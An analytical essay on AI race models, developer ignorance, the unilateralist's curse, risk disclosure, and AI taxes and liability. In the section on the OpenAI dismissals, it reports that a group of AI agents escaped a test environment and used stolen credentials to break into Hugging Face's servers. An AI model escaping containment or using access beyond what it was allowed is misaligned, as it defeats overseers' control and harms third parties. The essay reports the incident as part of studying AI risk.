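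In this model, ideal open source would stop the race. If every company published each capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. With one shared frontier, a company's extra research would move the danger and its own arrival date by the same fraction, a third, so the company would weigh them against each other just as the common rule does. But real releases come late, leave some research out, and reach foreign rivals. A pledge that leaves each company free to choose its speed, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, changes neither incentive.

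### When informed companies would slow down

The companies in that model choose one research share and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A company's capability is the total of its past development, and the frontier is the leading company's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate below the companies' top speed. A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. The rate at which it arrives, called the hazard, may rise as the frontier gets further above the threshold. Pacing here means advancing in step with the threshold.

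Suppose that a company's own progress at top speed raises its profits by 30% a year, while its rival's progress at top speed lowers them by 25%. Suppose also that safety advances at half the top speed, and that the hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold. Profits then grow by 5% a year if both companies race, and by 2.5% if both keep pace with safety.

- **Hazard below 2.5% a year.** Racing pays both companies better than pacing, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing.
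- **Hazard between 2.5% and 15%.** Both would rather pace. But a leader that slows to the threshold while its rival races gives up half of its own 30% growth, so it prefers to race too. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Hazard above 15%.** A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing still is.

In the lowest region, the companies race because racing is better for both of them, so an agreement would offer them nothing. Such a race can be too fast only because it harms outsiders, and the model leaves that harm out. Only in the middle region could trust alone end a race that both companies regret.

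Faster progress on safety lowers both limits, because pacing then means giving up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of the top speed, the limits in the example would fall from 2.5% to 1% and from 15% to 6%. So research that reduces ignorance about how to make AI safe could also weaken the incentive to race.

Gan's model produces the opposite result. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the full-speed risk drops from 75% to 63%, but the companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. Companies have less reason to delay because, with more knowledge, delay removes less danger. The two results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a safe speed that rises as safety research improves, while no speed is entirely safe in Gan's.

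### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more companies share the market, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical market size, the companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account of the work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

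A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it first, and there is a 10% chance that it ends in a catastrophe in which every company loses 20. With n evenly matched companies, each has an expected payoff of 10/n − 2. That is positive with four companies, zero with five, and about −0.3 with six. But if one of the six dropped out and the others carried on, its expected payoff would be −2, so it stays in. The example holds the danger fixed, but in the full model the danger rises as companies enter.

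Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few companies, they can also make it safer, because each company has more to spend on safety, but once the number of companies passes the critical size, they make it more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that fully informed companies could invest billions in AGI while wishing that nobody would. Such investment therefore does not prove that companies think AGI is worth the risk or, if it is not, that they have misjudged it. The result also offers a reason why leaders might build advanced AI while asking for regulation, since common rules would relieve the pressure to neglect safety. But it shows only what can happen, not whether today's industry is above or below the critical size, and a company that underestimated the danger would race in either case.

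### Does racing show that companies think the risk is low?

The highest of the three regions suggests a way to infer companies' beliefs from their behavior. If companies sure of a high hazard would pace, then companies that race presumably do not think the hazard is high. If the best available estimate of the hazard is high, their racing looks like evidence of ignorance.

One weakness is that what counts as "high" depends on profits. In the example, racing was still an equilibrium at a hazard of 14% a year, which is about an even chance of disaster within five years. A company's racing would therefore rule out only a belief that the hazard was even higher. The faster a company's own progress raises its profits, the less we can infer about its beliefs from the fact that it races.

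Companies may also be stuck in the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Informed leaders in the middle region would talk like this and race anyway. Leaders who wanted to appear responsible would do the same, so the remarks are weak evidence of how much risk Hassabis and Amodei see.

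Whether companies race also depends on how far the frontier has already advanced. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing models stay dangerous during a pause. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth and involves too much danger in the meantime, so companies keep racing even though they would have paced from a safer starting point. If they can hide new models for a time, joint racing can remain an equilibrium however high the hazard is.

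In Tan's model of a race already under way, greater damage from a shared catastrophe doesn't deter any company from deploying. It even widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy at an expected loss.

The two models differ on whether one company's restraint makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is closer to a race with a clear leader, the leader alone determines the danger and can reduce it by slowing down. Tan, whose model is closer to a race between equals, assumes that a rival is about to deploy anyway and that the winner takes nearly everything. Racing is therefore better evidence that a company believes the risk is low when it is well ahead of its rivals than when it is level with them.

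A company can also know exactly how dangerous the technology is and still be wrong about its rivals. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that each advance until they decide to stop for good. If they see each other's decisions immediately and trust each other to be rational, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, and the upper limit is where a company would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. These limits are close together in several versions of the model, so competition adds little there, which supports Barnett's doubt about the size of the effect. But if each company thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. Evidence about the technology would not help them, because they lack information about each other.

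*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people race when they know the odds. Participants raced in pairs. In each round they chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

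People chose the unsafe option no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and when they were falling behind. The comparison of the two risk levels was planned in advance, but the other two findings came from later exploration of the data. Unlike a shared catastrophe, the setback hit only the person who had taken the risk. Still, the participants knew the danger, so it would have been wrong to infer from their choices that they believed the risk was low.

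A company's caution doesn't clearly show what it believes about the danger, either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead companies to delay entry so they can learn from their rivals' experiments. A company might wait for that reason even if it thought the danger was slight.

### When ignorance looks like competition

Gan assumes a research share of 50% and solves for the strength of the contest that would make informed companies choose it, rather than estimating that strength from market data. The 50% share is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI's spending figures for Anthropic in the same year, $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving users, put its research share at about 60%.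 These figures predate any takeoff, though, and do not separate capability research from safety research.

The danger estimates have less support. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers "for the sake of example".

Because the research share is fixed in advance, the contest's effect is whatever remains after subtracting the other motives. At a 50% share, one more month of delay would cut the hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality explain why a company would turn down a cut of up to 0.75%, so the contest must explain the other 7.5%. Any motive missing from the model is therefore counted as part of the contest. If companies discounted future profits at about 33% a year, instead of the model's 3%, they would race just as fast without a contest.

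Underestimating the danger has the same effect. Suppose the true risk at full speed is 75% but the companies act on a lower figure. The benefit they see in a month of delay shrinks in proportion to the cumulative hazard they believe in, so a weaker contest between them could explain the same behaviour. The table recalculates the model's figures on that assumption.

| Full-speed risk the companies believe in | Cut in hazard they expect from a month's delay | Contest needed to explain a 50% research share | True risk once they learn the truth |
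|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 1.7% | about 1% | about 23% |
| 11.8% | 0.75% | none | 12% |

An outsider who saw only the research share could not tell these rows apart. In the bottom row there is no contest, and telling the companies the truth would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, the same 63-point reduction that removing the contest produces in the model. If the companies believed the risk was below 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push their research share above 50%.

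Real beliefs could be in that range. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 75%.

In the middle row, both diagnoses are partly right. Ending the contest without correcting the companies' mistaken belief would cut their research share to about 5% and the true risk to about 40%. Correcting the belief without ending the contest would cut the risk to about 23%, and doing both would cut it to 12%. Correcting the belief reduces the risk more than ending the contest does, although a reader of the original calculation would conclude that the contest was the main problem.

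The common rule gives a 6% risk only if whoever sets it knows the true hazard. If companies that believed in a 25% risk agreed on a rule and followed it perfectly, they would choose a research share of 0.72% and expect a risk of about 4%, but the true risk would be about 17%.

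## What might developers fail to know, and can bad incentives be the cause?

A developer may not know something because nobody does, or because it does not believe the people who do. Its leaders may also describe a danger accurately in public but act as if they did not believe in it.

Barnett's "knowledge problem" is mostly about effects that nobody can foresee. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but the long-run results depend on how millions of people, businesses and governments respond over decades. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an older mistake of this kind. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin lived off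 the land, so he had something to lose. A law that made him pay for all the damage would not have stopped him, because he expected almost none.

The risk of human extinction is different, because researchers have been warning AI companies about it for years. If the warnings are right, the companies have misjudged a danger that researchers described to them in detail.

### Inventors who harm themselves

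Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everybody. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, they ask why anyone would try to build it. They accept that incentives play some part. An engineer who thinks that OpenAI or Google will destroy the world anyway may decide to take the salary. Elon Musk, who had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", said in June 2025 that it was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary human error explains more of what the companies do.

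Some of their evidence comes from the history of science. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during decades of alchemy. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and insisted it was safe, got lead poisoning from it. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, doubted that cigarettes cause lung cancer and died of colon cancer, which is 39% more common among long-term smokers.

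These stories weaken Barnett's argument that developers would not race towards a catastrophe that would kill them too, because people in danger do not always find out about it or believe what they find. But the stories can't show how common such mistakes are, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them from three centuries of science and had no reason to list the inventors who were careful. Valier presumably knew that rocket engines can explode, so he may have accepted the risk. Midgley was defending his own product, which gave him a reason to think it was safe.

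Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism. Start-up founders tend to overestimate their chances, since people who expect to fail are less likely to try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about specific faults in the plan, and puts the chance of any difficulty at no more than 20%. A client would take that number as reassurance rather than an estimate.

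Another part of their explanation is that people get used to high risks. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Anaesthetists once had a milder version of this problem. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 encounters with an anaesthetist ended in death. Researchers had studied the deaths extensively, so anaesthetists did not lack information, but they thought their record was good compared with that of surgeons. When they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards in the 1980s, the death rate fell by a factor of a hundred.

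### When executives state the danger themselves

Many AI leaders have said in public that their work could end in disaster, so they are not ignorant in the way that Austin was. Amodei puts the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

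Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some AI executives do not deeply believe what they say about the risk. Before OpenAI existed, one of its future founders joked that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares see no grief or horror in such a remark, and no urge to do anything about the danger. They add that in 2015, talking about the end of the world could also attract attention and tens of millions of dollars. If they are right, these executives believe the risk is low, whatever number they give in public.

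They admit that this is a guess about other people's minds, and the same conduct has other explanations. An executive who sees a total risk of 25% may think that their own company adds only a point or two to it, as Shulman argued. Others may accept the gamble. In Jones's model, a risk of up to 29% was acceptable if AI would also double lifespans. Amodei's whole range is below that, so an executive who expected much longer lives could sincerely give Amodei's figures and still go ahead. Google's co-founder Larry Page and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have gone further and suggested that it might be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Better evidence about the risk would not change their minds, because they dispute how bad the outcome would be.

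Easy actions offer some evidence about who is sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies often justify their haste by saying that China would otherwise get there first. They argue that somebody who thought both outcomes horrible would at least bring up the idea of a treaty. The industry does better on that test now than when they wrote. Hassabis and Amodei have since spoken in favour of a joint pause. Three former OpenAI researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mention in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither fact proves much, though, because it is easy to support a pause that may never happen.

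Another report would do little for someone who can already state the probability. Anaesthetists improved when their profession set standards for what to monitor. A rule that tied specific precautions to a company's own published risk estimate might work similarly, because the estimate would then affect decisions whether or not anyone felt the risk.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Ignorance can lead to too much risk even if developers judge the danger correctly on average. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several developers could each release a system, all of them care only about the common good, and each estimates the system's overall value with some random error. The system comes out if any one of them thinks it is worth releasing, even if the others hold back. The decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

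If each developer has a probability p of mistaking a harmful system for a good one, the chance that at least one of N developers releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the system's true value is −1, and developers' estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of overestimating the value by more than 1 and so thinking the release worthwhile. The chance of a harmful release is 16% with one developer, 29% with two, 50% with four and 58% with five. None of them is selfish or prone to optimism. Making them pay for all the harm would not help, because the one that goes ahead thinks it is doing good.

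Barnett brought up the curse himself in his exchange with Sharpe, and granted that the people pushing AI hardest are probably the least worried. But he pointed out that if the most worried people can slow everyone down, they may delay the benefits for too long. Bostrom and colleagues agree that vetoes create this opposite problem, and give the United Nations Security Council as an example. The table applies their assumptions to five developers under four rules, for a system that does harm and for one that does an equal amount of good.

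| Rule | Harmful system (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial system (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release it | 58% | more than 99.9% |
| Any developer may block it | less than 0.1% | 42% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

Barnett thought the error to worry about depends on whether rapid AI progress is good or bad overall. That is true of the first two rules, but voting or sharing estimates would avoid most of both errors without anyone having to settle that question first. Getting developers to do either is difficult. Sharing takes time, may spread dangerous information, and often leaves people disagreeing. A vote works only if the optimists obey when they lose, an attitude Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended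 research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on safety guidelines.

A careful developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking why nobody else has acted. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when projects are as likely to be good as bad. With four developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. For the harmful system, that would cut the chance of a release from 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, therefore argues that whether the curse affects a group of agents depends on how they reason.

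*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more broadly, and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. Bostrom and colleagues take seriously a similar objection, that dissidents and mavericks have started much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have needed more independence because they deferred too much to authority.

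For AI, the model's weakest assumption is probably that developers make independent errors. They read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, as with a single developer, and a vote would not reduce it.

Developers are also a selected group. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project may leave out people who judged it to be bad and so never acquired the means. Yudkowsky and Soares say this selection happened when AI companies were founded, because the people who really understood the threat did not found any. Suppose that 20 people could have started an AI company, that doing so had a true value of −1, and that their estimates of this value varied as before. About three would have thought it worthwhile. If those three later voted on whether to continue, they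 would probably all say yes.

### Incentives to believe that AI is safe

All these errors could be honest. But after Barnett's criticism, Sharpe restated the case against the companies in a way that combines ignorance with bad incentives. Sharpe wrote that the rewards of AI create powerful incentives "to not think too hard about potential downsides". Motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they would like to be true, is easier when the motives are strong and the risks are spread out, uncertain and perhaps distant. On this view, developers really do underestimate the danger, partly because of money and competition.

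Barnett replied that motivated reasoning affects both sides, since people who want to slow AI down may have motives to dismiss its benefits. He saw no compelling reason to think either side was much more prone to denial, and he preferred to argue about how large the risks and benefits are.

That is good advice for judging who is right about AI. It is less helpful for explaining what developers do, because developers, unlike most of their critics, decide on releases. Critics' biases would matter as much if critics could veto releases.

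A bias that developers share also makes the unilateralist's curse harder to overcome. If the prospect of profit raises all five developers' estimates by 0.5, the chance that at least one releases the harmful system rises from 58% to 84%. If they share their estimates and act on the average, the same bias raises the chance from 1% to 13%, because averaging cancels random errors but not a common one. Including people with opposite motives, such as the advocates of slowing down whom Barnett considers biased, would offset some of the developers' bias.

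### Paying to find out

A developer can also remain ignorant without deceiving itself, because finding out costs money. In the earlier example, a developer would gain 5 from a release with a 1% risk of causing 1,000 units of harm. Suppose the risk comes from a hidden flaw. One system in ten has the flaw, and a flawed system has a 10% chance of causing the harm. A test that costs 1 would reveal the flaw.

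| Private share of harm | If the developer learned of a flaw | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Expects to lose 4, releases anyway | 0 |
| 10% | Expects to lose 10, holds back | 0.5 |
| 100% | Expects to lose 100, holds back | 4.5 |

With a 10% share, the developer would hold back a system that it knew to be flawed, and save 5 by doing so. But the test has only a one in ten chance of finding a flaw, so it is worth 0.5 to the developer and costs 1. The developer therefore skips the test and releases the system without knowing whether it is dangerous. With a 4% share, it would not run even a free test, because no result could change its decision. With a full share, it would not release an untested system, and the test would let it release the nine in ten that are sound.

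The developer with a 10% share of the harm is ignorant of the flaw, and a warning would stop the release. But it would not test its next system either, because it pays for tests only when its share exceeds 15%. Asking whether a developer would act differently if it bore all the harm but its beliefs stayed the same can therefore mislead, because bearing all the harm would have led it to run tests that might have changed its beliefs.

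Shavell (1992) showed in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that strict liability leads injurers to acquire as much information about risk as society would want. Because they pay for all the harm they cause, avoiding it is worth as much to them as to society. His result does not account for insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) found in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that with insurance, the private value of information can be negative under both strict liability and negligence. A company that has not tested its product can buy insurance at an average price. If it tests, it may turn out to be a higher risk and have to pay more. A cautious company may therefore prefer to skip the test and pay the certain average price.

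### Duties to disclose

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a legal duty to publish bad results, meant to stop companies from hiding them, can reduce the number of tests companies run. In the paper's model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm its product will do to buyers. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers distrust a silent firm, but they cannot tell whether it found something bad or never looked, so a firm with bad results loses less by staying silent than by disclosing them.

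In a small version of the model with a straight-line demand curve, half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A firm earns 9 if buyers know that its product is safe, 1 if they know that it is dangerous, and 4 if they think the chances are even. A test costs 2 for half the firms and 10 for the rest.

If firms must disclose their test results, testing gives a firm an even chance of earning 9 or 1. That averages 5, only 1 more than the 4 it earns without testing, so no firm tests. Without the duty to disclose, every firm with a cheap test uses it, and a quarter of all firms announce that their products are safe. Buyers infer that a silent firm's product has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous, and silent firms earn about 2.8. Testing now gives a firm an even chance of earning 9 or 2.8, which averages 5.9. That is about 3.1 more than a firm earns without testing, and more than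 a cheap test costs.

Nobody learns anything under a duty to disclose, whereas under voluntary disclosure a quarter of the firms know that their products are dangerous and hide it. Polinsky and Shavell find that either arrangement can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the benefit of the extra good news exceeds the harm from the hidden bad news and the extra tests are cheap enough. This problem remains under a negligence rule, but strict liability removes it because buyers are always compensated, so they don't need to know about the risk, and firms include the expected harm in their prices.

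A government could avoid the trade-off by ordering the tests as well as the disclosure, but it often knows too little to decide which tests to order. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

The model fits AI imperfectly. In the model, the harm falls on buyers, who react to bad news by buying less. If an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people, customers have less reason to react, and a developer would fear bad news mainly because of how regulators, courts and the press might respond. A developer that finds a flaw in private may also be able to fix it, which makes hidden tests more useful than in the example.

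Polinsky and Shavell also assume that buyers learn nothing about one product's risk from another's, which is doubtful for AI models that companies build in similar ways. Friehe and Schulte (2026), cited in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), examine how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect testing, and consider correlated risks between products. In Ding's model, developers have another motive for silence, because a warning may reveal their progress to competitors.

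Medical devices provide some evidence that news about one product affects the makers of others. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had let makers of some devices withhold reports of harm, and released 6 million of the withheld reports. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from firms reacting to information about competitors' products, rather than from firms losing the ability to hide information about their own. The study did not measure testing, so it does not show whether companies stopped looking for problems.

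### The OpenAI dismissals

The people in a company who know most about a danger often don't decide on releases, so executives can be ignorant of things their own staff know. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about how freely such knowledge may be shared. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

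ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on October 9 OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It gave no details of what they had done, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

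The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He was METR's technical contact during the investigation, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say they followed the working norms of the time. They fear that their former colleagues can no longer tell what the company permits, and will be afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

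If the researchers are right, OpenAI's commercial interests are making it harder for people inside and outside the company to learn about risks. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule, and such rules can also help information flow because teams share more with colleagues they trust to keep it private. We can't tell from the public statements which account is true. The METR report shows that OpenAI let outsiders investigate a serious failure only weeks earlier. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid conversations that the rules allow.

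## Which problem do taxes, liability and insurance fix?

Taxes, liability and insurance make a developer pay for harm to other people, so they look like remedies for bad incentives. They may also help with ignorance, depending on when the developer pays and whose estimate of the risk sets the amount.

The developer in the earlier example would gain 5 from a release with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, but it bears only 10% of the harm and believes the risk is 0.1%. Making it pay for the other 90% after an accident does not stop the release, because it expects to lose only 1 in total. A regulator who knows the true risk could stop the release by charging the developer 9 in advance, which is the expected harm to everyone else. This charge exceeds the gain and doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. But a regulator who also believed the risk was 0.1% would charge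 only 0.9, and the release would go ahead.

### Taxing harm and taxing risk

A developer pays an ex-post Pigouvian tax when harm occurs, and the tax equals the damage to others. This makes the developer bear a larger share of the harm but doesn't change how likely the developer thinks harm is. A developer pays an ex-ante tax when it releases a system, and the tax equals the damage the regulator expects. This replaces the developer's estimate with the regulator's, so the regulator's estimate needs to be good.

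Guerreiro and colleagues showed that a tax on realised harm fails if the developer is too optimistic. They also examine taxes on expected harm. In their model, such a tax could in principle lead every developer to the best decision, but the regulator would have to know what each developer believes, even though the tax is supposed to make those beliefs irrelevant.

Developers' beliefs still matter because they affect how large a trial each developer wants. If the risk is uncertain enough, it is best to release a system to a limited number of people first and decide about everyone else after seeing the results. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the trial more and wants a larger one than society would choose. A tax that corrected for this would have to be higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

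To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that a trial with n thousand people has a probability of √(n/100) of revealing whether a system is safe. That is 40% with 16,000 people and 60% with 36,000. If the trial shows that the system is safe, a full release is worth 80 to the developer and to society. If the result is bad or unclear, the system stays off the market. For each thousand participants, the trial causes 0.5 in expected harm to society, after subtracting what the system is worth to them, and the regulator sets the tax so that the developer pays for this harm.

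The regulator thinks the system has a 50% chance of being safe, so it values a trial at

0.5 × 80 × √(n/100) − 0.5n

which reaches its maximum of 8 with 16,000 people. A pessimistic developer who agrees with the regulator chooses that number. An optimistic developer who puts the chance at 75% chooses 36,000 people, and by the regulator's estimate that trial is worth only 6. The table compares three policies, assuming that the regulator can't tell the two developers apart and thinks each type equally likely.

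| Policy | Pessimist's trial | Optimist's trial | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that makes the developer bear 0.5 per thousand people | 16,000 | 36,000 | 7 |
| Best single tax, which makes it bear 0.65 | about 9,500 | about 21,300 | 7.7 |
| Cap of 16,000 people | 16,000 | 16,000 | 8 |

A higher tax shrinks the optimist's trial, but it makes the pessimist's too small. The cap works for both because a developer that paid no tax and bore none of the harm would want to sell to everyone, whatever it believed about the risk.

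Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise limits the developer to a trial of a set size, often called a sandbox. In the second, the regulator looks at the results and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this rule achieves the best outcome without the regulator having to find out what the developer believes. If nobody could reverse a release, a trial would have no value, and the regulator would allow or forbid the system at the start.

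The result shows that an ordinary tax achieves less than the cap, but not how much less. In the example, the best single tax achieves 96% of what the cap does. An unusual tax that took all the revenue of any developer choosing a different trial size could match the cap, but it would in effect be a rule with a fine attached.

The two-stage rule also depends on three convenient assumptions: everyone sees the results of the trial, no developer is more pessimistic than society, and the regulator's beliefs are correct. The second matters because a cap cannot make an overcautious developer run a larger trial. The third matters because a mistaken regulator would choose the wrong cap, just as it would have chosen the wrong tax.

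Customers' ignorance can widen the gap between what the developer wants and what is good for society. People normally pay less for a product they expect to harm them, which gives the developer some reason for caution. If they overlook the harm, they pay the full price. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of people who rely on chatbots to save effort and neglect the long-term effects on their memory. Even when customers overlook the harm, the two-stage rule still does better than a tax.

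### The taxes that politicians have proposed

Most current proposals for AI taxes have little to do with correcting risky decisions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers and infrastructure and to limit environmental damage. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

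A one-time tax on stock costs a company the same whether its next release is safe or dangerous, so it gives the company no reason to choose the safe one. A tax on profits does only a little more. If the government took half of the developer's gain in the example, the gain would fall from 5 to 2.5, still far more than the 0.1 the developer expects to lose. An electricity tax makes large training runs more expensive and might slow the race a little, but a careful company pays as much as a careless one that uses the same amount of power.

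To correct behaviour, a government needs to tax something that it can measure, that is close to the harm, and that the company can reduce. Meters measure electricity and water use, but Faivre and Cen point out that it is hard to separate AI from a data centre's other work, and that a gallon of water matters more in a dry region. They describe the capabilities, probability and expected harm involved in catastrophic risk as "inherently speculative". A tax on models above a certain size would encourage companies to stay just below the limit, and lower rates for models that pass safety tests would encourage them to satisfy the tests without reducing the danger. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on exceptional profits might suit the risks of very large models, but concede that such taxes don't distinguish good uses from bad ones.

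Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with climate change to explain why he prefers liability to a tax. A ton of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well understood amount to climate risk, but tracing a particular harm to a particular emission is extremely difficult. He expects the opposite with AI, where nobody can say how much risk one decision at a company adds, but investigators can often trace a harm to a particular system and the people who built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a less optimistic assessment of tracing AI harms to their causes, and if it is right, liability loses some of this advantage.

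A poorly targeted tax can still reduce ignorance if the government spends the money well. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI standards and oversight. A single AI company spends billions on research. The US Food and Drug Administration pays for part of its tobacco regulation with fees from tobacco companies, and similar fees could pay for independent tests of AI systems. These fees would not need to match each system's risk, because their purpose is to pay for knowledge. But unless the law reserves the money for oversight, a government may spend it on something else.

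### Strict liability and negligence

Liability does not require a regulator to estimate harm in advance, because courts act only after harm has happened. Its effect on a developer before then depends on what the developer expects, and this differs between the two main liability rules.

In the simplest model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), strict liability and negligence both lead well-informed people who can pay for any harm to take the right precautions. Under strict liability, they take any precaution that saves them more in damages than it costs. Under negligence, they take the precautions the court requires, because they then owe nothing. The rules differ in how much of a risky activity people do. Careful drivers still have some accidents, but under negligence they don't pay for them, so they drive more than they should.

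For a developer, the equivalent is releasing a system it should have kept back. Suppose precautions costing 2 would lower the risk of the release from 1% to 0.4%, and the developer bears none of the harm unless a court makes it pay. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent 6 units of expected harm. But a careful release still costs 6 in total, 2 in precautions and 4 in expected harm, and the gain is only 5. If nobody else benefits, it is better not to release the system. The table shows what the developer does under each rule, depending on how far it underestimates the risk.

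| The developer believes in | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The true risk | Holds back: expected harm 0 | Releases with precautions: expected harm 4 |
| A quarter of the true risk | Releases without precautions: expected harm 10 | Releases with precautions: expected harm 4 |
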